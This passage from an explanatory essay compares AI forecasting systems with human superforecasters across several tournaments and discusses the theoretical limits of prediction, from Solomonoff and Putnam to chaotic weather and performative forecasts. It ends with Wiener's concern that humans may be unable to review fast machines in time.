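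More elaborate systems divide forecasting into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes one by the start-up Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

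A forecast often starts from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For example, a volcano that has erupted 12 times in 60 years has about a 5 percent chance of erupting in any three months. Suppose the ground is now shaking in a way that came before half of past eruptions but otherwise happens in only 5 percent of three-month periods. This evidence multiplies the odds of an eruption by ten, which raises the chance to about 34 percent.

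Other questions depend on several things all happening. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system split the research among subagents, which are copies of a model. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. It reasoned that someone would have to develop a treatment against more than 200 viruses, get it approved in time and persuade people to use it for a mild illness. Even if each step had a 40 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 6.4 percent. A system from another company, Preseen, said 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake.

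A language model gives somewhat different answers each time it runs, so most winning bots combine several forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most also adjust their probabilities for calibration and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. For instance, if events that a bot gave a 90 percent chance have happened only 80 percent of the time, its builder can have it report 80 percent instead. The minimum and maximum reduce the penalty for a confident mistake, which is very large under a logarithmic score.

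Metaculus estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves, though it can't turn a weak model into a leading one. Winning bots averaged about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for other bots. This is only a correlation, and builders who add a second source may also be more careful in other ways. The surrounding software seems to matter more than it used to, because one of Metaculus's own simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

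### Training on past questions

Developers can also train the model itself on questions whose answers are already known. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a fairly small model with 14 billion weights. They used about 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 more that they generated artificially. Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a probability.

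The model makes several attempts at each question and is rewarded for a low Brier score instead of a correct proof or working code. If the event happens, training favours the reasoning behind a forecast of 80 percent over the reasoning behind a forecast of 60 percent. On a single question this may just reward luck, since 80 percent may have been too high. Over thousands of questions, overconfident reasoning loses more reward than it gains.

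Turtel and colleagues also had to change a standard training method, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards on that question. Because of this division, a question where the model's forecasts range from 60 to 61 percent can affect the weights as much as one where they range from 10 to 90 percent, so they removed it. With seven forecasts combined, a trained model had a Brier score of 0.193 on held-out questions. This was statistically indistinguishable from the score of o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of late 2024, and the trained model was better calibrated. In simulated betting, it made $127, while o1 made $92.

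Developers can also test a system on past questions by giving it a snapshot of old data. They can then change its instructions and rerun it on the same question as often as they like. Human forecasters can't retry a question this way, because they can't forget how things turned out.

When a model is tested on past questions, the answers can leak into the test. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this happens in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search engine restricted to old pages may return one edited later, or rank pages using what later turned out to be important. The model may have trained on more recent text than its developer realises. Even the choice of questions can give the answer away. Suppose a developer in 2026 uses only questions that have already resolved, including one on whether a certain leader will resign before 2030. The answer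 must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. A system can therefore do very well on past questions and then do worse than expected on new ones.

### Three live comparisons

The main comparisons avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. They differ in almost every other respect.

| | FutureEval | ForecastBench | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | team of ten professionals | median of a group of superforecasters | anyone who enters |
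| AI | team of ten bots | individual systems | individual bots |
| Same questions for both? | yes | no, people last answered in 2024 | yes |
| What counts | the forecast at one set time | the forecast as submitted | forecasts over the whole period |
| Latest result | people ahead by a tiny margin | best systems statistically level | bots first, second and fifth |

FutureEval, which Metaculus runs, is the most direct of the three. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals forecast 99 of them, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. With so many bots, some would score well on those 99 questions by luck, so Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its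 members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave the outcome 50 percent and the professionals 60 percent, the score is 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

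| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. The interval beside it was calculated from the p-value he reports, 0.935.

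The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four tournaments. A score of −20 corresponds to the professionals giving the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did, for example 61 percent instead of 50. By spring 2026 that advantage had shrunk to about 1 percent. The interval also became much narrower, although the number of questions hardly changed, because the gap between the two teams' scores varied less from question to question.

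### Why "no significant difference" isn't a tie

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. A test with too few questions can produce a high p-value even when one side is clearly better. The summer results are compatible with either team leading by around 6 points, so they are weaker evidence of equality than the spring results, even though the measured gap was smaller.

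To show that the teams are practically equal, a tester would first have to choose the largest gap that doesn't matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. If that gap were 2 points either way, and questions varied as much as in spring, the test would need about 320 questions even if the measured gap were exactly zero, and the professionals answered 99. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie.

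The professionals also had the better score on 64 percent of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a hundred tournaments. But a forecaster can win most questions and still have the worse average score. If events happen 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 99 percent beats one who says 95 percent on 19 questions out of 20, but has the worse average because its score on the twentieth is so much worse. Something like this may have happened in spring, when many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals'.

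People do better against bots in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. In summer, professionals still took the top four places but held only six of the top ten. Luck should help the top bot more than the top professional, because it is the best of 274 rather than the best of ten, and this makes the professionals' lead more impressive. But the ranking uses total points rather than averages, which puts bots that miss questions at a disadvantage. One of Preseen's bots had the fifth-highest average in the spring table but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

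Bots can do better as a team than these rankings suggest because pooling their forecasts cancels some of their errors. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team of ten scored −1.25. Larger teams did worse, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Adding a forecaster helps only if its contribution outweighs its errors, and most of the lower-ranked bots apparently contributed too little.

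The difference between single models and teams also explains why forecasts of when AI would catch up seem to conflict. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That projection was based on individual models with a standard prompt, so it is consistent with the near-tie that teams of specialised bots had reached by spring.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

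The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. The one-sided p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for the best system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values have the same limitation as the one in FutureEval, and the institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap substantially.

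Half of the comparison is based on "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of armed conflict. A typical example is whether a share price will be higher in a month. A language model can look up many such series and calculate how often each one rises, so it isn't surprising that AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions first, in May. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern unusual events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well.

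Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The most important is that the superforecasters answered questions in mid-2024, while the current systems have answered different, later ones. ForecastBench tries to correct for differences in difficulty. As a simplified example, if superforecasters beat a reference forecaster by 0.02 on the 2024 questions and a new system beats it by 0.02 on the 2026 questions, they count as equal. This works only if the reference forecaster was equally good both times, which becomes harder to be sure of as the years pass.

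Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also argues that many market questions are easier to look up than the label implies, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Entrants can see the market's price too, and forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to be accurate, and human forecasters do it as well, but it shows little about how a system would do on questions without a market, which are often the ones governments and companies want answered.

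Testing a new group of superforecasters on the same questions as the current systems would settle the first objection. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to recruit such a group in autumn 2026.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

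A bot won that season's Cup, although Astral Codex Ten had reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning.

This is still weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people. Anyone may enter the Cup, so the best human forecasters may not have taken part. The Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck can easily change the order of the leaders. By July, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the summer top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to around fortieth.

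The Cup's scoring also favours machines, because it rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and on day 40 a court ruling practically decides it. A bot that checks the news every day updates its forecast at once. An equally good human with a job and fifty questions to follow might not notice for a week, and would lose points every day until then. De Neufville mentions that Preseen's bot monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, and read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. Such constant attention is useful to anyone who needs up-to-date forecasts, but it counts for much less in FutureEval, which scores the forecast at one set time.

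### Money won on prediction markets

Some developers cite their betting profits as evidence. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

That multiplied his money by about 55,000. If the odds are fair, a gambler with no skill has at most a 1 in N chance of ever multiplying his stake by N, however he bets, so Summer's chance of doing this by luck was at most about 1 in 55,000. But people heard about him because he won. Millions of Americans use these markets, and if a million unskilled gamblers each tried something equally risky, as many as 18 could do as well. Most users surely bet more cautiously than this, so luck alone isn't a likely explanation. Preseen's bots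 also came second and fifth in the spring FutureEval bot tournament, which is better evidence of skill because the organisers recorded every entrant's results.

FutureSearch made 6 percent in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, where it bets when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. A gain of this size could easily come from a few lucky bets.

Even a profit earned through skill doesn't show that an AI is more accurate than the best human forecasters. To make money, a bettor only has to be more accurate than the market price, and many small markets attract few careful traders. A program can check hundreds of markets a week and make a little money on each, while a person may need hours to find and study one. This fits the explanation Summer gave Astral Codex Ten for why he couldn't repeat his success, which was that there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and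 his AI had already taken it.

### Why de Neufville changed his mind

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He doubted that language models were the right tool, because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. In August 2026, he wrote that the models were now close to the best human forecasters, and that the models' solutions to open problems in mathematics had removed that doubt.

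He also now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once did, though he still thinks language models generally have worse judgement than people. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. To predict whether a government will fall, a person might go by a general sense of how such crises end, while a machine can look up every comparable crisis and count how often the government fell. If judgement is partly a substitute for work that people don't have time to do, a machine with poor judgement can still match them by doing that work.

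This explains why AI systems could improve so quickly at forecasting, and why they first caught up on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The explanation is less convincing for events with few precedents to count. De Neufville also notes that the systems can't read some web pages, occasionally misapply probability, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. He works with Preseen, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he compares the bots' recent tournament successes to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove the bots are equal to humans.

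### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Nearly all of these results concern whether something will happen within a few months. People making decisions often want answers to conditional questions, about what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

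A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the economy is already in trouble before an American election. If it is, the Democrats have a 70 percent chance of winning, and there is a 50 percent chance of a recession the next year. If it isn't, these chances are 40 and 10 percent. Assume the election result doesn't affect the economy. The chance of a recession is then about 32 percent if the Democrats win and 20 percent if they lose, so a voter might wrongly conclude that Democrats cause recessions.

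A forecaster can avoid this mistake by considering the two states of the economy separately. Within each state, the chance of a recession is the same whoever wins. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people to forecast one by one. A machine could forecast them all, though the computing would cost more. At least one company already does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method helps only if the system includes the right factors.

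Testing causal forecasts is hard because nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. They can then compare the decision's true effect with a system's forecast. A system that forecasts well in the game might still fail on real politics, where it doesn't know the rules.

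AI progress has been unusually hard for both people and machines to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Astral Codex Ten cites this as one example of forecasters underestimating how fast AI advances. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, but forecasters have repeatedly erred in this direction. This may be because starting from a base rate and adjusting a little works badly when progress keeps accelerating.

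There is hardly any evidence on how well AI forecasts events several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge there, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. A five-year forecast from today's best system can't be scored until 2031, when the system will be long out of date. Researchers would like to get an answer immediately by asking a model with no knowledge of recent decades to forecast them. They would have to keep every document from those decades out of its training data, because even a few could reveal the outcomes.

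## How much better than people could any predictor be?

Mathematicians can prove some things about the best forecasts any human or machine could make, without checking how actual forecasts turn out. They start from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It has very strong guarantees, but no computer can run it.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor estimates the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, which can encode almost any record, including share prices and English text. It takes every program whose output matches the sequence so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. The probability of a 1 is the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to those whose next output is 1.

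Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints 0101 and then only 1s, and is 14 bits long. The shorter program has 2⁴, or 16, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a 16/17 chance, about 94 percent, that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the predictor uses only the longer one.

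A program may also output probabilities instead of definite symbols. In the general form that Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Solomonoff Induction*, the probability of a whole sequence x is a weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w(1) × μ₁(x) + w(2) × μ₂(x) + …

Here μᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to x, and w(i) is that program's weight. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking minus the logarithm turns this into a guarantee about log loss:

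total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of program i + log₂(1/w(i))

If a program has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than the program's, for any sequence of any length. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence exactly, the program's loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the general result that the number of errors on such a sequence is of the order of the sequence's complexity.

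Solomonoff's own bound, from 1978, also covers sequences with an element of chance. It compares his predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared difference between their probabilities has an expected value limited by K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution. For zeros and ones, the formula is

expected total of (ξₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

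where ξₜ and μₜ are the two predictors' probabilities for a 1 at step t. If K is 100 bits, the total is at most about 35, even over an endless sequence. An error of 10 percentage points in the probability could therefore last for only about 3,500 predictions. The predictor still can't foresee a coin toss, but it soon learns to give each side 50 percent.

These guarantees don't show that Solomonoff's predictor would beat people in a short contest. If it would take a billion bits to write a person's way of forecasting as a program, the guarantee allows the predictor to finish a billion bits behind that person. Someone who answers 50 percent to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions loses only 1,000 bits, so the guarantee rules out nothing in a tournament of that length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the approach, accepts that the starting weights can matter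 a lot in the short term. The predictor would probably need to read a great deal before it could compete, just as a person does.

### Why no computer can run it

No general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a year will ever print its next symbol. The prediction depends on the answer, because each program that eventually prints something adds to the weight of one possible next symbol.

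A computer can approximate the ideal predictor's prediction by running more programs for longer. As it finds more programs that produce a given sequence, its estimate of that sequence's probability can only rise. But the prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move up or down. Sterkenburg explains that the approximations eventually settle, but a later one isn't always closer than an earlier one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no approximation a computer can run keeps the ideal predictor's long-run behaviour.

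Solomonoff thought his predictor could still serve as a "gold standard" for real ones. Sterkenburg objects that this standard gives engineers almost no guidance. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and for any real prediction method, someone could choose a universal computer that makes it count as an approximation of the ideal.

### Putnam's sequence that always does the opposite

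Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that a better design can't solve the problem. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam showed that no predictor that is itself a program can eventually learn every pattern a program can generate, because anyone who has the predictor can use it to generate a sequence it never learns to predict.

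One simple predictor expects each symbol to be followed by whatever followed it last time. If the symbol hasn't appeared before, it predicts 0. This predictor can learn 111111 and 010101. We can defeat it by running it at every step and writing down the opposite of what it predicts.

| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
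| 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence repeats 1100 forever after its first three symbols. The predictor is wrong every time, although a child would soon see the pattern. A predictor that uses the last two symbols instead of one would learn this sequence, but the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats it. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because the procedure then picks whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, so the true symbol never gets more than 50 percent.

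Putnam's example of a pattern was a law about the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. He argued that scientists could discover such a law if it were true, so an adequate method should be able to discover it too. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Carnap replied that no physicist would take a law like this seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Carnap's restriction is reasonable for much practical forecasting, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that the method can learn everything.

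### Legg's theorem about complexity

Shane Legg's 2006 paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows how complex a very general predictor has to be. Legg's argument uses Putnam's sequence, which is about as simple as the predictor that fails on it. The program for the sequence is the predictor's program plus a short instruction to reverse each output. If the predictor is 500 bits long and the instruction takes 20, the sequence has a complexity of at most 520 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n.

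A predictor can still be simpler than some of the things it predicts. A very simple program can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a million random digits. Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

Sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely hard to generate. Legg shows that a single simple predictor, given enough time, learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the 300th symbol, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No weather system or election could involve that much computation, so the theorem sets no practical limit on forecasting them.

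### Do people escape these limits?

An experimenter can defeat a person in the same way, by asking for each prediction and then showing the opposite symbol. Putnam nevertheless thought human science had an advantage. Scientists propose hypotheses and use the first one on their list that fits the evidence so far. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it.

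Sterkenburg points out that this method works only because its hypotheses come from outside it. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a complete supply would have to come from something no program can imitate. A machine with access to the same supply would do just as well. Putnam's proof therefore gives people an advantage only if human thinking does something that computation can't, which needs a separate argument.

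The argument from Gödel's theorem was one attempt to show that people do something no program could calculate. Nadin makes another in *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing*. He holds that a living thing's present state depends partly on possible future states, and that an ordinary computer could manage this only by being in two states at once. His example is a cat, which turns over as it falls, unlike a stone. But a system needs only a present estimate of a possible future to act on it, and Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor already calculated such an estimate. Nadin also describes an Apple patent for a phone that senses a fall and uses its vibration motor to turn in the air and protect its screen. The cat is much better at this, but that isn't evidence that it does something no program could calculate.

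### Weather and the growth of small errors

Forecasts of a physical system can be limited even when its laws are completely known. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they dominate. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, such as 0.1011001…, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. This moves every digit one place to the left. The number is at least one half whenever its first digit after the point is 1, so someone who knows ten digits can say whether it is at least one half now and for the next nine steps. After that, reasoning doesn't help, because the answer depends on digits nobody measured.

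If errors double every T days, an error of size e takes T × log₂(E/e) days to reach size E. Suppose T is two days and a new instrument measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the error must double ten more times to reach its old size, and the forecast stays useful for about twenty days longer. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about forty days. A person and a machine that start from the same measurements both face this limit.

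The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double much faster than errors in large ones. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there could therefore be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however fine the measurements. For example, if halving the size of the smallest measured feature added two days to the forecast, and each further halving added 60 percent as much time as the one before, then endless halvings would add only 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 days in total.

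Meteorologists have usually put the limit of day-by-day forecasting at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network trained on past weather to make forecasts. They adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 to make the forecasts match the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

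A forecaster in 2020 couldn't have done this, because the adjustments used the later weather. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time. When they used the same conditions in another network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments made up for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly imply that there is no limit. If GraphCast has the same fault, it is a poor tool for finding the real limit.

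For ordinary weather forecasts, neural networks now match the best physical models and often beat them. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast beat the leading model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, up to ten days ahead. The European Centre has run its own network alongside its physical model since 2025. Results are weaker at longer range. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) found that its networks' forecasts four to six weeks ahead were nearly as good as those of the major centres but had low skill.

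These studies all compared machines with other machines, since nobody expects an unaided person to calculate next week's weather, but people still adjust the machines' output. David Novak and colleagues (2014) examined two decades of work at the United States Weather Prediction Center. Its forecasters improved on the European Centre's physical model by 5 to 15 percent at predicting heavy rain a day ahead. But they didn't beat the best automatic method, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. So in weather forecasting, machines are far ahead of people working alone, but probably only slightly ahead of experts who use them.

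### How predictable are people's lives?

Social forecasting has no equations like those for the atmosphere, so researchers have tried to find its limits by experiment. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families from each child's birth. The teams had 12,942 variables, collected up to the age of nine, and had to predict six outcomes at 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family faced eviction. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

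The measure was R², the share by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means a typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple formula with four inputs, chosen by a researcher in the field, did almost as well.

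The teams used very different methods but tended to make errors about the same families, which suggests that the main problem was missing information. The challenge shows that a lot of data and a sophisticated method aren't enough to predict accurately. It didn't include human forecasters, so it can't show whether a teacher or social worker who knew a family would have done better.

To find out what was missing, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families. They distinguish errors that no method could avoid with the given data from errors that a method makes because it has learned imperfectly. If a parent dies when a child is 12, the data recorded by age nine may contain no sign of it. If a rare combination of circumstances reliably harms a child's grades, 4,242 families may be too few for a method to learn the pattern. Data on more families would reduce the second kind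 of error but not the first. Richer data on each family might also reduce the first, though not for events that nobody could observe in advance. The researchers expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) studied how widely posts spread on Twitter, where data are far more plentiful. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network whose rules they knew. Even there, slight uncertainty about a post's quality greatly reduced how accurate any predictor could be. An early reader who happens to pass a post on can start a long chain, so two equally good posts may reach very different numbers of people.

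### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about them. In 1960, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay asked whether a perfect predictor could tell someone what she was about to choose. Suppose it has a complete description of Anna's brain and calculates that she will order tea. If she believes this forecast, her brain is no longer in the state that the calculation assumed, so she may order coffee. The predictor could instead look for a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But the forecast's accuracy would then depend on her believing it, so she wouldn't be making a mistake if she rejected it.

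MacKay concluded that before Anna chooses, there is no complete prediction of her choice that she would be bound to accept. A predictor that keeps its forecast secret can still be right every time. But if Anna is determined to do the opposite of whatever she hears, she behaves like Putnam's sequence, and no announced forecast of her order can be right.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical treatment in *Performative Prediction*, their name for cases where a prediction affects its own outcome. They call a predictor stable if it is the best one for the outcomes that result from its use. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if a well-known forecaster says it is safe, but customers withdraw money when the forecast is worse. If the forecaster announces a probability q, the true chance of failure is

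0.1 + 0.6q

A forecaster who learns from old records starts by giving some banks a 10 percent chance of failure. Of the banks with that forecast, 16 percent fail, so she raises her figure to 16 percent, and then 19.6 percent fail. Each correction is 0.6 times the last, so the figures settle at 25 percent, where the forecast matches the result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor whenever outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the loss function.

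The stable forecast doesn't get the best score. At 25 percent, the expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the forecaster instead announces that failure is impossible, only 10 percent of banks fail and her score improves to 0.10. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A low score for an influential predictor may therefore reflect its influence as well as its foresight.

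Sometimes no forecast can remain accurate once people react to it. Suppose a road has a 90 percent chance of a traffic jam, but so many drivers avoid it when the forecast exceeds 50 percent that the chance drops to 10 percent. Any forecast up to 50 percent is too low, and any higher one is too high. In a 1954 paper on election polls, Herbert Simon showed that a forecast that remains accurate does exist if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast, without a jump like this one.

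In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods. History depends on what people discover, and nobody can know today what they will first discover tomorrow, because they would then already know it. Popper included calculating machines in this argument, since he thought they couldn't predict their own future results either.

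Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a predictor's own discoveries, but a machine could still predict what people will discover. If the machine finds a proof first, it can forecast that mathematicians will find it later. A forecaster can also estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing its content, as people did when they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. That forecast turned out badly, but it was still meaningful. Popper's argument also applies to people as much as to machines, so it doesn't show that people will stay ahead.

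### Which tasks leave room for improvement?

The Brier score gives a way to separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. If p is the true chance of an event given the available information, and q is the forecast, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A better forecaster can reduce only the second part. Suppose p is 30 percent and a person says 50 percent. Her expected score is 0.21 + 0.04, or 0.25, and a perfect predictor with the same information could lower it by only 0.04. If the question is whether some ten-digit number is prime, p is either 0 or 1. If she says 50 percent again, her score is still 0.25, but a machine that does the calculation can reduce it to zero.

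A predictor could therefore improve on people most in tasks where the available facts determine the answer but people can't do the calculation, such as factoring large numbers and proving theorems. It could also improve on them a good deal where the facts make an answer likely but people combine them inconsistently, as the admissions committees did, or can't read enough of them, as with the neuroscience papers. No predictor can do better than people at guessing the toss of a fair coin. Forecasts of a child's grades six years ahead, or of the weather on a particular day two months from now, seem unlikely to improve much unless someone collects better information.

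The limit on prediction is harder to locate for elections, wars and prices. On the questions that Tiwari and colleagues studied, the existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.076 after correction for calibration. A perfect predictor would score 0, so no predictor could improve on those forecasts by more than 0.076, but nobody knows how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that social systems have a ceiling on predictability, and write that its position is unknown.

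The ceiling also depends on what a predictor has read. Chandak and colleagues found that their language model forecast much better when it could search old news, even though they withheld anything from the month before each question's answer was due. Because a machine can read far more than a person, it can pass the limit set by the person's information. How far it could go depends on how much evidence about the future the record already contains, which nobody has measured.

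## If a machine predicts better than people, can people still check it?

A machine that has read far more than any person may base a forecast on evidence nobody has time to go through. Its users then have to decide whether to trust an answer they couldn't have reached themselves. Norbert Wiener described a version of this problem in 1960, when machines were ahead of people mainly in speed.

### Criticism that comes too late

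Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he worried that this understanding might come only after the machine had finished. Suppose a trading program makes 1,000 decisions a second, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each one. Reviewing a single second of trading would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The reviewer could criticize every decision, but too late to prevent any losses it caused.

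Samuel could switch off his checkers program, but Wiener pointed out that a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his legs.

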